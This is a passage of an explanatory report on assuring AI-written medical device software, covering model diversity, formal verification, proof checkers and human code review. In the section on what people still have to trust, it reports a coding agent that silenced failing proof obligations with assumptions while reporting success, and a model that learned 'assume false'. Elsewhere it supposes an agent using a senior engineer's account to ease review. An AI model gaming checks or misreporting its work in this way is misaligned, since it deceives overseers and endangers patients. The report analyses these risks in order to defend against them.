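A month later, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on many more problems. The models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The team discarded every solution that failed any of three basic tests, much as an acceptance test would, and examined where the remaining solutions failed.

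About 66% of pairs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. For edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 72%. A pump company should expect the same pattern because its dangerous inputs (a power cut, a missing clock reading) are also edge cases.

Nogueira and colleagues measure how much overlapping failures reduce the benefit of voting by dividing the actual improvement by the improvement expected if failures were independent. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. With independent failures, voting would have raised it to roughly 0.95, so the actual improvement was 0.44 of the improvement expected under independence.

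| How the solutions in a group of three differ | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and rewording the prompt helped least. Asking the same model to be "a sceptical senior engineer" in a second session changes little about where that model is likely to fail. The choice of second model also matters. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain in groups of three, while some pairs of weak models gained very little.

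Different failures can also have the same cause. In one problem, a program had to work out from the layout of a grid which values were connected. Thirty-four partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignoring the layout. Comparing only the test results would have made the mistakes look much more varied than they were.

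The models were small or already old by late 2026, so the exact shares may not apply to current ones. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems favour independence because they are precise and self-contained, whereas real requirements add ambiguities that several models can misread in the same way. However, stronger models had more distinctive failures in their data, so the overlap between the best current models could be smaller, but only a new experiment can settle that.

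### Disagreement as a test

A second program can be useful during development even if it never runs in the pump. In back-to-back testing, engineers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. They don't have to work out the expected results in advance, so they can try millions of dose sequences with little effort. If one limiter counts by the clock hour and the other uses a moving window, they will give different results for a request at 11:01, and a clinician can decide which is right.

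According to Bishop, this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults in the reactor protection programs, but only 18 of 27 in some of the launch programs and 123 of 270 in a third experiment. He suggests that differences in procedure partly explain the gap. In the reactor project, engineers analysed all three programs whenever any two disagreed. The other two experiments counted a fault as found only if the majority was right, so they did not count faults when a correct program was outvoted.

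This matters even more with agents, because a common misreading can easily win a majority vote. Suppose 90% of a model's limiters use the clock hour instead of the moving window. If the company generates ten and takes a vote, the clock hour will almost certainly win. But there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten uses the moving window, in which case an engineer who investigates every disagreement will find the problem. The company should therefore use extra versions to find questions for people to answer, not to settle those questions by vote.

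Agreement is much weaker evidence, because two programs can contain the same fault. Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined an old argument they describe, that testers can accept an output as correct whenever two versions produce it because the versions are unlikely to share a fault. The agents' shared geometry mistake is another counterexample, since two programs that both contained it would have agreed on every wrong answer it caused.

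### Models that review code

Most companies that use a second model ask it to review the first model's change, not to write another program. Littlewood and Strigini see a possible advantage in giving the checker a different job, because it has less opportunity to make the same mistakes. For example, a short routine could read the motor's log and find the largest number of steps in any 60 minutes. It is simpler than the limiter, and its designer can make it strict, perhaps with an alarm at 950 steps, if the hospital can tolerate more false alarms. A model that judges whether the limiter is correct has a much broader job. It must interpret the requirement for itself, and it can misread "any 60 minutes" just as the builder did.

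Language models that grade text often favour their own output over that of other models. This bias, called self-preference, can also cause a reviewing model to fail. Removing the author's name may not prevent this, because a model's code has a recognisable style. Nogueira and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.76 between C++ programs by the same model and 0.55 between programs by different models, on a scale where 1 means identical. They did not test whether a reviewer responds to that similarity.

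Self-preference and shared errors need different remedies. A reviewer that rates familiar code too highly may judge it better if the company asks for an input that makes the program fail, because whether the program fails does not depend on the reviewer's preferences. This does not help if both models misread the task in the same way, because the reviewer will take the wrong behaviour for correct.

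The Littlewood and Miller formula applies to review with a small adjustment. Let θ_A be the chance that the builder makes a mistake on a given task, and θ_B the chance that the reviewer misses it. A faulty change gets through when both happen, so the company wants a reviewer with a low average miss rate (ability) and low covariance with the builder (diversity), but these two goals can conflict.

Suppose the builder has made 100 faulty changes, of which 50 are misreadings of the requirement and 50 are slips. The first reviewer is the same strong model that built the code, and it catches 90% of the slips but only 20% of the misreadings. The second is a weaker model from another provider, and it catches 60% of the slips and 40% of the misreadings. A year later, a better builder still makes 50 misreadings but only 10 slips.

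| Reviewer | Faulty changes missed, out of 100 | Faulty changes missed a year later, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, same model as the builder | 45 | 41 |
| Weaker, different provider | 50 | 34 |
| Both, if their misses are independent within each kind of fault | 26 | 24 |

The strong reviewer is better at first, but the different one is better a year later. The numbers are invented, but in projects with human programmers, misreadings have also made up a larger share of faults as slips disappeared. Bishop cites a German experiment in which problems with the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Using both reviewers is best in both years, provided the company can handle two sets of false alarms.

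The available experiments tend to favour ability over diversity. In Ron and colleagues' study, the programs written with OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance tests never failed on the million inputs, while the average voting group failed 131 times. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below GPT-OSS alone at 0.98. In Sion and April's experiment, a verifier from another provider detected no more seeded faults than the builder's own tests. But the first two studies measured how well models write programs, and the third tried only one outside model, so none isolates the effect of diversity on review. A company could reasonably choose the most capable reviewer first and add a different model second.

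Keeping the reviewer apart from the builder also has a drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately developed software versions for its 777 airliner because they would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. Airbus did use separately developed versions on several aircraft, though the aircraft's certification did not rely on them. In the pump's pipeline, an isolated reviewer should still be able to ask the clinician who wrote the 10 ml requirement about it, but does not need the builder's explanation of what the requirement means.

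The company can measure how much a second reviewer adds by having both reviewers read changes it knows to be faulty. Suppose that, of 200 such changes, reviewer A misses 40 (20%) and reviewer B misses 50 (25%). If their failures were independent, about 10 changes would get past both. If 30 get past both instead, B catches only 10 of the 40 that A missed, or 25%, compared with 75% of faulty changes overall.

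The 200 changes must come from a source other than the two reviewers, such as complete checks by engineers or faults found in use, because the reviewers' reports would omit any change that both missed. This kind of measurement also cannot support very strong claims. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. In the assurance case for release 4.2, the company should therefore credit reviewer B with catching 25% of the faults that remain after A's review, not 75%, and only for changes similar to the 200 it measured.

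## Can a proof checker remove the need to trust the model?

A reviewing model can repeat the builder's mistakes because it has to judge whether the code is right. A proof checker, by contrast, is a conventional program that reads a precise statement about some code and a proof of that statement, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof, so a company can let an untrusted model write it.

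The method works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of four statements that cannot all be true at once: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". On a large problem of this kind, a solver (a program that searches for true or false values that satisfy every statement) may have to explore a huge number of possibilities. A checker only has to follow a list of hints. In the example, if x were false, "x or y" would make y true and "x or not y" would make it false, so x must be true. Then "not x or y" makes y true, which contradicts "not x or not y". Because the checker doesn't have to search, it can be a small program.

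Proofs about real software can be far too long for anyone to read. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system, and produced 1.6 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. Nobody has to read most of those lines if Rocq accepts them and they prove the intended theorem.

### A contract for the limiter

Suppose a simplified pump accepts one command a minute, and its motor turns at some point during that minute. The specification allows at most 1,000 motor steps in any 60 consecutive minutes. An engineer can express this as a contract, which states what a routine may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its output. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks the assumptions with "requires" and the guarantees with "ensures".

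```
method Decide(recent: seq<nat>, n: nat) returns (d: nat)
  requires |recent| == 59 && Sum(recent) <= 1000
  ensures  Sum(recent) + d <= 1000
  ensures  Sum(recent) + n <= 1000 ==> d == n
{
  if Sum(recent) + n <= 1000 { d := n; } else { d := 0; }
}
```

Here "recent" lists the steps delivered in each of the previous 59 minutes, n is the number requested, and d is the number the limiter allows. The first guarantee sets the limit, and the second requires the limiter to allow any request that fits within it. Without the second guarantee, a limiter that refused every request would satisfy the contract, even though the patient would get no drug.

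The engineer writes the contract and the agent writes the line between the braces. The verifier then works out the proof obligations, which are the statements that must hold for the program to satisfy the contract. If S is the sum of "recent", they are:

| Situation | What must hold | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The request fits, so d = n | S + n ≤ 1,000 | The program has just tested it |
| The request does not fit, so d = 0 | S ≤ 1,000 | The contract lets the routine assume it |
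| A minute passes, the oldest entry leaves the list and d joins it | S − oldest + d ≤ 1,000 | S + d ≤ 1,000, and no entry is negative |
| The pump starts with 59 zeros in the list | 0 ≤ 1,000 | Arithmetic |

The last two obligations concern the code that keeps the list and calls the limiter. They ensure the limiter's assumption holds every minute, however long the pump runs, so the proof covers every possible sequence of commands.

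Dafny sends the obligations to a solver, which looks for a counterexample. If the agent had left out S and compared n alone with 1,000, the solver could find one, such as 900 recent steps and a request for 200. Dafny would reject the program, and the agent could use the counterexample to repair it. In Lean and Rocq, by contrast, somebody writes out the whole proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step.

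### What people still have to trust

When a checker accepts the limiter, the manufacturer still relies on several things that the proof does not establish:

- the specification, because the checker has no access to what the clinician meant;
- the checker itself, and any solver whose answers it accepts;
- the translation of the program into the form that the checker reads;
- the compiler;
- the model of the hardware, such as the assumption that memory keeps its contents and the clock never runs backwards;
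- any assumptions that somebody has added to the proof.

An agent can easily cheat by adding assumptions. Dafny accepts the line "assume false", and every later obligation then succeeds because anything follows from a falsehood. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failing obligations with an assumption and still reported success, and a research model that learned to use "assume false" in the same way. Simple programs can catch this. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) rejects any file that drops a clause of the original contract or contains a known bypass.

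Solvers and checkers also have defects. Philipp found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers that could make them accept false claims. One of the solvers was Z3, which Dafny relies on. Philipp's remedy is to make the solver write a proof certificate for a separate verified checker. At first, the proof of that checker did not cover the printing of the verdict. Someone could swap two exit commands so that the checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and the altered program still passed verification. Philipp later extended the proof to cover the printing.

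### A valid proof of the wrong requirement

Now suppose the contract counts steps by the clock hour. It replaces the list with a single hourly total, "used", and guarantees that used + d never exceeds 1,000. The obligations are even easier to prove than before. The checker accepts the limiter without any added assumptions, but a patient can still receive 20 ml in two minutes. The program satisfies its specification (P ⊨ S), but the specification does not guarantee the requirement.

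The contract with the 59-entry list is also wrong, though the mistake is harder to see. Suppose the motor delivers 1,000 steps at the end of minute 1, nothing for the next 59 minutes, and 1,000 steps at the beginning of minute 61. No 60 consecutive entries include both doses, so the contract allows them. But the doses are just over 59 minutes apart, so the patient receives 20 ml in less than an hour. The list needs 60 entries, because a 60-minute span can overlap 61 of the pump's minutes.

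The obligation about starting with 59 zeros has another problem. The zeros are correct for a new pump but may be false after a power cut, so the proof is valid only if the list survives a restart.

### How often specifications are too weak

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) say a good specification is both sound (every correct program satisfies it) and complete (every program that satisfies it is correct). Their benchmark contains 1,006 programming-contest problems with expert-reviewed specifications. The team then turned most of the output guarantees into small programs and ran them on deliberately wrong answers, which exposed 60 incomplete guarantees. One specification, for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted positions −9 and −8.

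A pump company can test its contract in the same way, by checking that it forbids a history with 10 ml at 10:59 and 10 ml at 11:01. A clinician who cannot read Dafny can still suggest such histories. Like any test, this finds only the mistakes that the examples expose.

Without such checks, a high verification rate can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs guaranteed nothing about their output. Dafny had still proved other properties, such as that the programs would eventually stop. Only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separately defined specification. That figure understates the useful guarantees, since one written directly into the program can be just as strong.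 The model was also imitating an example that contained none.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires the link to a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could have caused others.

### Recent success rates

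Models have become much better at writing proofs during 2026. In Xie and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems on its first attempt and an adequate specification for 57.2%. Given both the specification and the code, it produced a proof in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, for only 13.8%. It completed the whole task, from description to verified program, for 6.8%.

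By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had restated the benchmark's specifications as 1,325 theorems in Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved them all (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. This result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, because the Claude agents could revise their proofs after feedback and GPT-5.5 had a single attempt. But it shows that writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle for problems of this size. The agents received both the specifications and the code, and Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well the method will work when somebody has to write a specification from scratch.

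Results in Dafny have also improved. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore missing hints to an existing program so that the verifier accepts it. The best success rate in the original study was about 68%. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model later reached about 89%, and Breen and colleagues' system reached 92.7%. When that system also had to write the program, it succeeded on 56.4% of 250 competition problems and on 28% of the hardest. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that models did better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean on the same algorithms. They struggled with Verus's syntax and cited nonexistent theorems in Lean.

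Larger systems remain difficult. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests models on proofs about the designs of real systems, such as methods that keep several computers in agreement. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties. The same model had proved all ten theorems in a sample from Serbanuta and colleagues' set, so success on contest problems is a poor guide to success on a whole pump.

AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presents GNAT Foundry, a commercial tool that combines AI code generation with proof in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. A company considering GNAT Foundry would need to know the tool's success rates on software like the company's own.

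### FORGE

Few makers of safety-critical products program in Dafny or Lean. FORGE, a system from Wei, Zhu and colleagues (June 2026), lets the agent write ordinary Java and then extracts the formal models from it.

An engineer first writes numbered requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the program in a restricted style of Java that FORGE can analyse. FORGE translates the program into a state machine, which lists the controller's modes and the events that move it between them, and prepares input for three verifiers. Dafny checks a contract for each change of mode. FDR4 searches for endless internal loops and for states in which the controller cannot respond to anything. Isabelle, a proof assistant, proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain conditions always hold. A further check looks for empty obligations, such as a condition that is just "true". When a check fails,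 FORGE sends the agent a correction request that points to the relevant lines of Java.

| Case study | Requirements | Lines of Java | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRanger, a ground robot | 23 | 221 | 2 |
| Last Response Engine, which keeps an underwater vehicle safe | 51 | 613 | 2 to 3 |
| Chemical Detector, a robot that looks for gas leaks | 81 | 618 | 2 to 3 |

Wei and colleagues ran each case five times, and all 15 runs ended with a program that passed every check. None of 30 programs written in a single attempt passed every check. In another 15 runs, the agent saw compilation and extraction errors but not the verifiers' results, and every final program failed at least one verifier. The agent needed feedback from the verifiers to pass them.

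It is less clear how many dangerous faults the feedback removed. All ten single-pass programs for the Chemical Detector failed to compile. All ten for SRanger clashed with "clock", a reserved word in the verification tools, and that clash is weak evidence of whether the robot would have behaved safely.

A more serious weakness of FORGE as certification evidence is that its verifiers examine models extracted from the Java, and nobody has proved that the extraction preserves the program's meaning or qualified the tools that perform it. FORGE also derives the Dafny contracts from the Java program. If an agent misread the requirement and wrote a clock-hour limiter, FORGE could copy the misreading into the contract and then verify the limiter against it. A separate check finds requirements that no code implements, but it cannot show whether the code implements the other requirements correctly.

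Wei and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe FORGE's output as evidence for an engineer to review, and write that certification would also need validated requirements, independence and tool qualification. They tested only one family of models, on three similar controllers.

### Credit for proofs in aviation

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant replace some tests with proofs. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues) describes the conditions that DO-333's drafting group proposed. The analysis must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Somebody must check that the formal statement is at least as strict as the requirement in ordinary language, and a reviewer could catch the clock hour at this step. The applicant must also show that anything proved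 about the source code remains true of the compiled program, and must still test the compiled program.

A proof does not run any code, so an applicant cannot use test coverage to judge whether it is thorough enough. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain the four activities that replace coverage. For the limiter, they would mean:

- proving each requirement in full and justifying every assumption, such as the list surviving a power cut;
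- showing that the requirements specify an output for every input, including a missing clock reading;
- showing that the dose does not depend on anything it shouldn't, such as the brightness of the screen;
- searching by review for code that serves no requirement.

Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests of individual functions on the A400M, A380 and A350. Its engineers write the contracts during design, and a tool then tries to prove that the C code satisfies them. This took less effort overall than testing, partly because it made the software easier to maintain. The advantage should be larger for a company whose agents change the code every day. Airbus still relies on tests for timing, for hardware behaviour and for how the functions work together.

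None of these conditions depends on who wrote the code or the proof, so in principle an agent could write both.

### Qualifying the checker instead of the model

An applicant who claims credit for a proof may have to qualify the tool that checked it, but this is a much smaller task than qualifying the model that wrote the proof. The checker's main operational requirement is to accept a certificate only if it proves the stated claim. Whether a certificate does so always has a right answer, the checker gives the same result each time, and engineers can test or even verify the whole program. If the checker wrongly rejects a valid proof, the company loses time but nobody is harmed. The company can also switch to a new model without qualifying the checker again, which removes one of the worst difficulties with qualifying a coding agent.

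Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, built such an arrangement for Kind 2, the model checker in one of NASA's trial qualifications. To check the translation that comes before the proof, they have two separately developed programs translate the same design, then prove that the two translations behave alike. This gives some confidence in the translation but no guarantee, since both programs could contain the same error.

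Agents can even build the checkers. In Philipp's project, they wrote all the checkers and the proofs about them, and a person reviewed only the specifications. When Philipp tested the setup with deliberate defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the ordinary tools around them, meant to protect specifications and detect bypasses, let defects through in six places. A pump company should therefore run its checker on a machine that the coding agent cannot change.

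### Static analysers and verified compilers

A static analyser examines a program without running it and looks for fixed kinds of fault, such as a calculation that overflows. Many analysers need no contract, so a company can apply them to everything an agent writes. Some are sound, which means they can prove that a fault never occurs. Moy and Ledinot report that at Dassault Aviation, one such analysis proved about 85% of the conditions that flight-control software relied on, and engineers used deductive proof for the rest.

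Other analysers check coding rules. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for short programs that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software. An analyser found between 13 and 67 violations in each program. The models are now old, each wrote only one program, and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. But the experiment shows why a company should run the analyser instead of accepting a model's assurance that it followed the rules. A program with no violations could still get the dose wrong, because the coding rules don't cover the 10 ml requirement.

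A verified compiler covers a different part of the chain. Researchers proved that CompCert, a C compiler, produces machine code that behaves as the source program prescribes. The proof applies to every program the compiler translates, including those that agents write. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, CompCert was qualified in early 2026 for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners, the first time applicants could claim credit for using a compiler in critical avionics. Agents may make such compilers easier to extend. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks and kept its main correctness theorem. But a verified compiler does not check whether the source program does what its users need, so it will translate a clock-hour limiter as faithfully as any other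 program.

### Properties that resist proof

Most contracts specify what a program computes but not how long it takes. Breen and colleagues ran 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the original contest tests, and only 38 passed. The other 89 exceeded the time or memory limits, partly because converting Dafny to Python produces slow programs. None failed by giving a wrong answer. A limiter that calculates the right dose a second too late could be as dangerous as one that calculates the wrong dose. Airbus uses formal tools to calculate the longest time its programs can take, but those tools analyse the compiled program, so a proof about the source code cannot replace them.

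Physical behaviour enters a proof only as an assumption. Even with a valid proof of the 1,000-step limit, an engineer has to measure how much each step delivers.

Usability is even harder to put into a contract. A proof can establish that the pump's screen always shows the dose a nurse entered, but it takes trials with nurses to find out whether a tired nurse will notice that it shows 100 instead of 10.0.

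Some requirements are too vague to prove. If a hospital asks for alarms that are "not misleading", an agent can invent a precise definition and prove that the software satisfies it. Even if the proof is correct, someone who knows the ward still has to decide whether the definition is right.

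## Can human review fill the gap?

However good the tools become, somebody has to decide whether a specification matches what the clinician meant. Human review also has a formal role, because an unqualified agent can still write the pump's limiter if people fully verify its output. In *AI-Based Tooling*, slides for ELISA's June workshop, Charrier (2026) wrote, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop." EASA warned in September that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." Both statements can be true, because a reviewer adds assurance only with enough time to examine a change and a good chance of noticing what is wrong with it.

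### How much people can read

Suppose the pump company's agents change 10,000 lines of code a day. Large projects already approach this rate. The OpenAI team that built a product without typing any code had more than a million lines after five months, or over 9,000 per working day. If a careful reviewer covers 200 lines an hour, 10,000 lines take 50 reviewer-hours. If each reviewer can read closely for five hours a day, the company needs ten full-time reviewers.

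The figure of 200 is an assumption, but an experiment gives a rough check on it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 50 hours of 29 developers doing 72 reviews of small, human-written programs. If the reviews were spread evenly across the programs, the developers covered about 18,000 lines, at no more than 360 an hour. At that speed, 10,000 lines would take 28 hours. A pump's software would probably take longer, because the experiment's programs needed no specialist knowledge and most of the problems planted in them were flaws such as duplicated code.

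A company with only two reviewers would need each to read 1,000 lines an hour, nearly three times as fast. The limiter is short enough for an engineer to spend a whole morning reviewing it. Review capacity becomes a problem when agents also keep rewriting the code around it.

### How many faults reviewers find

The most direct recent evidence on AI-written code comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a defect that they missed in the other two. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

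Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In one task, a program that totalled a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
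|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages. Most participants did check, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own work. Rerunning the familiar limiter test, with 9 ml delivered and 2 ml requested, would be another such check. Requesting 10 ml at 10:59 and again at 11:01 would reveal a clock-hour limiter, provided the reviewer realised that the second delivery was wrong. In five of the 35 tasks with revealing evidence, the participant did not recognise the defect from it.

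Participants were also poor judges of their own success. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

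These rates may not apply to a pump company. Only seven participants were advanced programmers, one said the tasks felt low-stakes, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. But if a company's reviewers did no better, an approved change would be only somewhat less likely to be faulty than an unreviewed one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and reviewers catch 39 of these and approve every sound change. Then 61 of the 961 approved changes are faulty, or 6.3%, compared with 10% before review.

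Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code seems to change what they say they would do more than how thoroughly they review. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. About 44% would block such a change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a colleague's change. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 practitioners looked at human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as a model's. They looked at the labelled code for longer, but their measured thoroughness did not change. The experiment did not score whether they found the planted faults.

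In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the author as human or AI had no statistically supported effect.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated the same four pieces of code. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to the ratings, but engineers rated the code higher when it was attributed to a principal engineer rather than a junior one. An agent that submits changes from a senior engineer's account might therefore get an easier review.

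### Over-reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for independent evidence. According to the research summarised in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), explanations can make people rely more on an AI whether or not it is right, and people also rely on it more when checking is laborious. A long pull request with a fluent description creates both conditions.

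A run of good results may also make reviewers less careful. When a silent defect immediately followed a visible failure, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is no more than a hint. If the effect is real, reviewers will tend to check more reliable agents less carefully. If an agent gets one change in 100 wrong, a reviewer who reads ten changes a day will see a fault about once every two weeks.

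The company could plant known faults in the review queue and, before each release, remove any that reviewers miss. This might keep reviewers alert and would measure how well they do. If they catch 29 planted faults in a row, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such faults (0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%). The claim would not extend to faults of a different kind, such as a misreading that the people planting the faults share.

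Personal responsibility may also help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a named approver who has to read 2,000 lines in a morning will still not have enough time.

### What happens in real projects

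In public projects, people and their tools often accept agents' changes quickly. In one set of pull requests, examined in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the agents' merged changes were merged within six minutes of creation. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour could read 20 lines in that time. Among merged changes that drew a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. For agents' fixes to slow software, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a median of 1.2 hours to merge and 24.3 hours to rejection.

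A pull request that merges quickly may still have been checked, since a developer may have watched the agent work and tested the result before opening it. Some merges are also fast because they are automatic, and others may be fast because teams give agents their easiest jobs. However, Rahman and colleagues cite repository studies in which many of the agents' pull requests received no human review, and even a recorded review may have been only a glance.

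Bodkin and colleagues tried to measure attention more directly, using merged pull requests from 224 organisations with public AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Throughout this period, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others.

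Comments may have fallen because reviewers paid less attention, but the code may also have needed fewer comments, AI reviewers may have dealt with the minor points, or the changes may have contained more routine text. The comparison between the two groups is also less reliable because AI use often leaves no trace, and the second group probably contains a lot of AI-written code. The fall is still a reason for concern, since earlier research cited by Bodkin and colleagues linked participation in review to fewer defects after release.

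Reverts (when a team undoes an earlier change) and incidents would better measure what reviewers miss, but public figures are scarce and hard to interpret. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome, because teams also undo sound changes when they redesign a program. Google's one-third fall in rollbacks could reflect better agents, better tests or easier changes. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies that link AI use to more releases, longer hours and more repairs after release, but more releases would lead to more repairs even if each release were as good as before.

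One controlled comparison is more reassuring about maintenance. Alenezi describes an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers, in which some extended programs that others had written with or without AI assistance. The time taken to extend the programs and the quality of the result did not differ significantly between the two groups of programs. The experiment tested developers using AI assistance, so its findings may not apply to agents that work alone.

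### Smaller changes

The simplest response to overloaded reviewers is to limit the size of each change. The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over AI slop* lists a limit of 500 lines per pull request among the measures that developers propose or already use. Rahman and colleagues' respondents also gave more weight to limited size when they judged AI-written changes. The finding that people accept more incorrect revisions in complex code indirectly supports a size limit. But complexity is not the same as length, and the experiment did not test the effect of splitting large changes.

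Splitting a large change into twenty changes of 500 lines still leaves 50 hours of reading, and a fault can arise from two changes together. In the pump's software, one change might move the limiter's count to a new area of memory, and another might make the restart routine clear that area. Each looks harmless alone, so somebody has to see both to notice that a restart would erase the count. The company would save more time by forbidding agents to reorganise code that the task does not require them to touch.

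### Review scaled to risk

Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 lines can affect the dose. Two engineers each read these at 100 lines an hour, which takes ten reviewer-hours in total. A third engineer reads a random tenth of the other 9,500 lines at 200 an hour, which takes just under five. The company needs about 15 reviewer-hours instead of 50, and the code that can affect the dose gets more attention than before.

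The saving comes from leaving 8,550 lines unread, so the company cannot claim that people fully verified the agent's output for those lines. It therefore needs a separate argument that the unread lines cannot affect the limiter, perhaps because the limiter runs on its own processor with its own memory. Without such separation, a fault in the code that draws the screen could overwrite the step count.

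A company also has to identify correctly which changes need human review. Even experienced developers can misjudge how risky a change is, and an agent's own rating would be one more unverified output. A fixed rule is safer, such as sending engineers every change to a listed set of files, including the build configuration and the list itself. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests AI review agents to see which kinds of change and project they handle badly. The results could help a company decide where to assign human reviewers, but a benchmark cannot show that teams that assign them this way release fewer faults.

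### Review of specifications and evidence

Reviewers could instead read the specification, the expected test results, and the assumptions behind any proof, since these determine whether the code is right. The limiter's contract, for example, had only three clauses.

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents said that their own reasoning through critical cases could be sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a colleague's change. They also relied less on test coverage when the change was AI-written. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 practitioners used the prompt shown with the code, either as a requirement to check against or as background, which helps only if the prompt is right.

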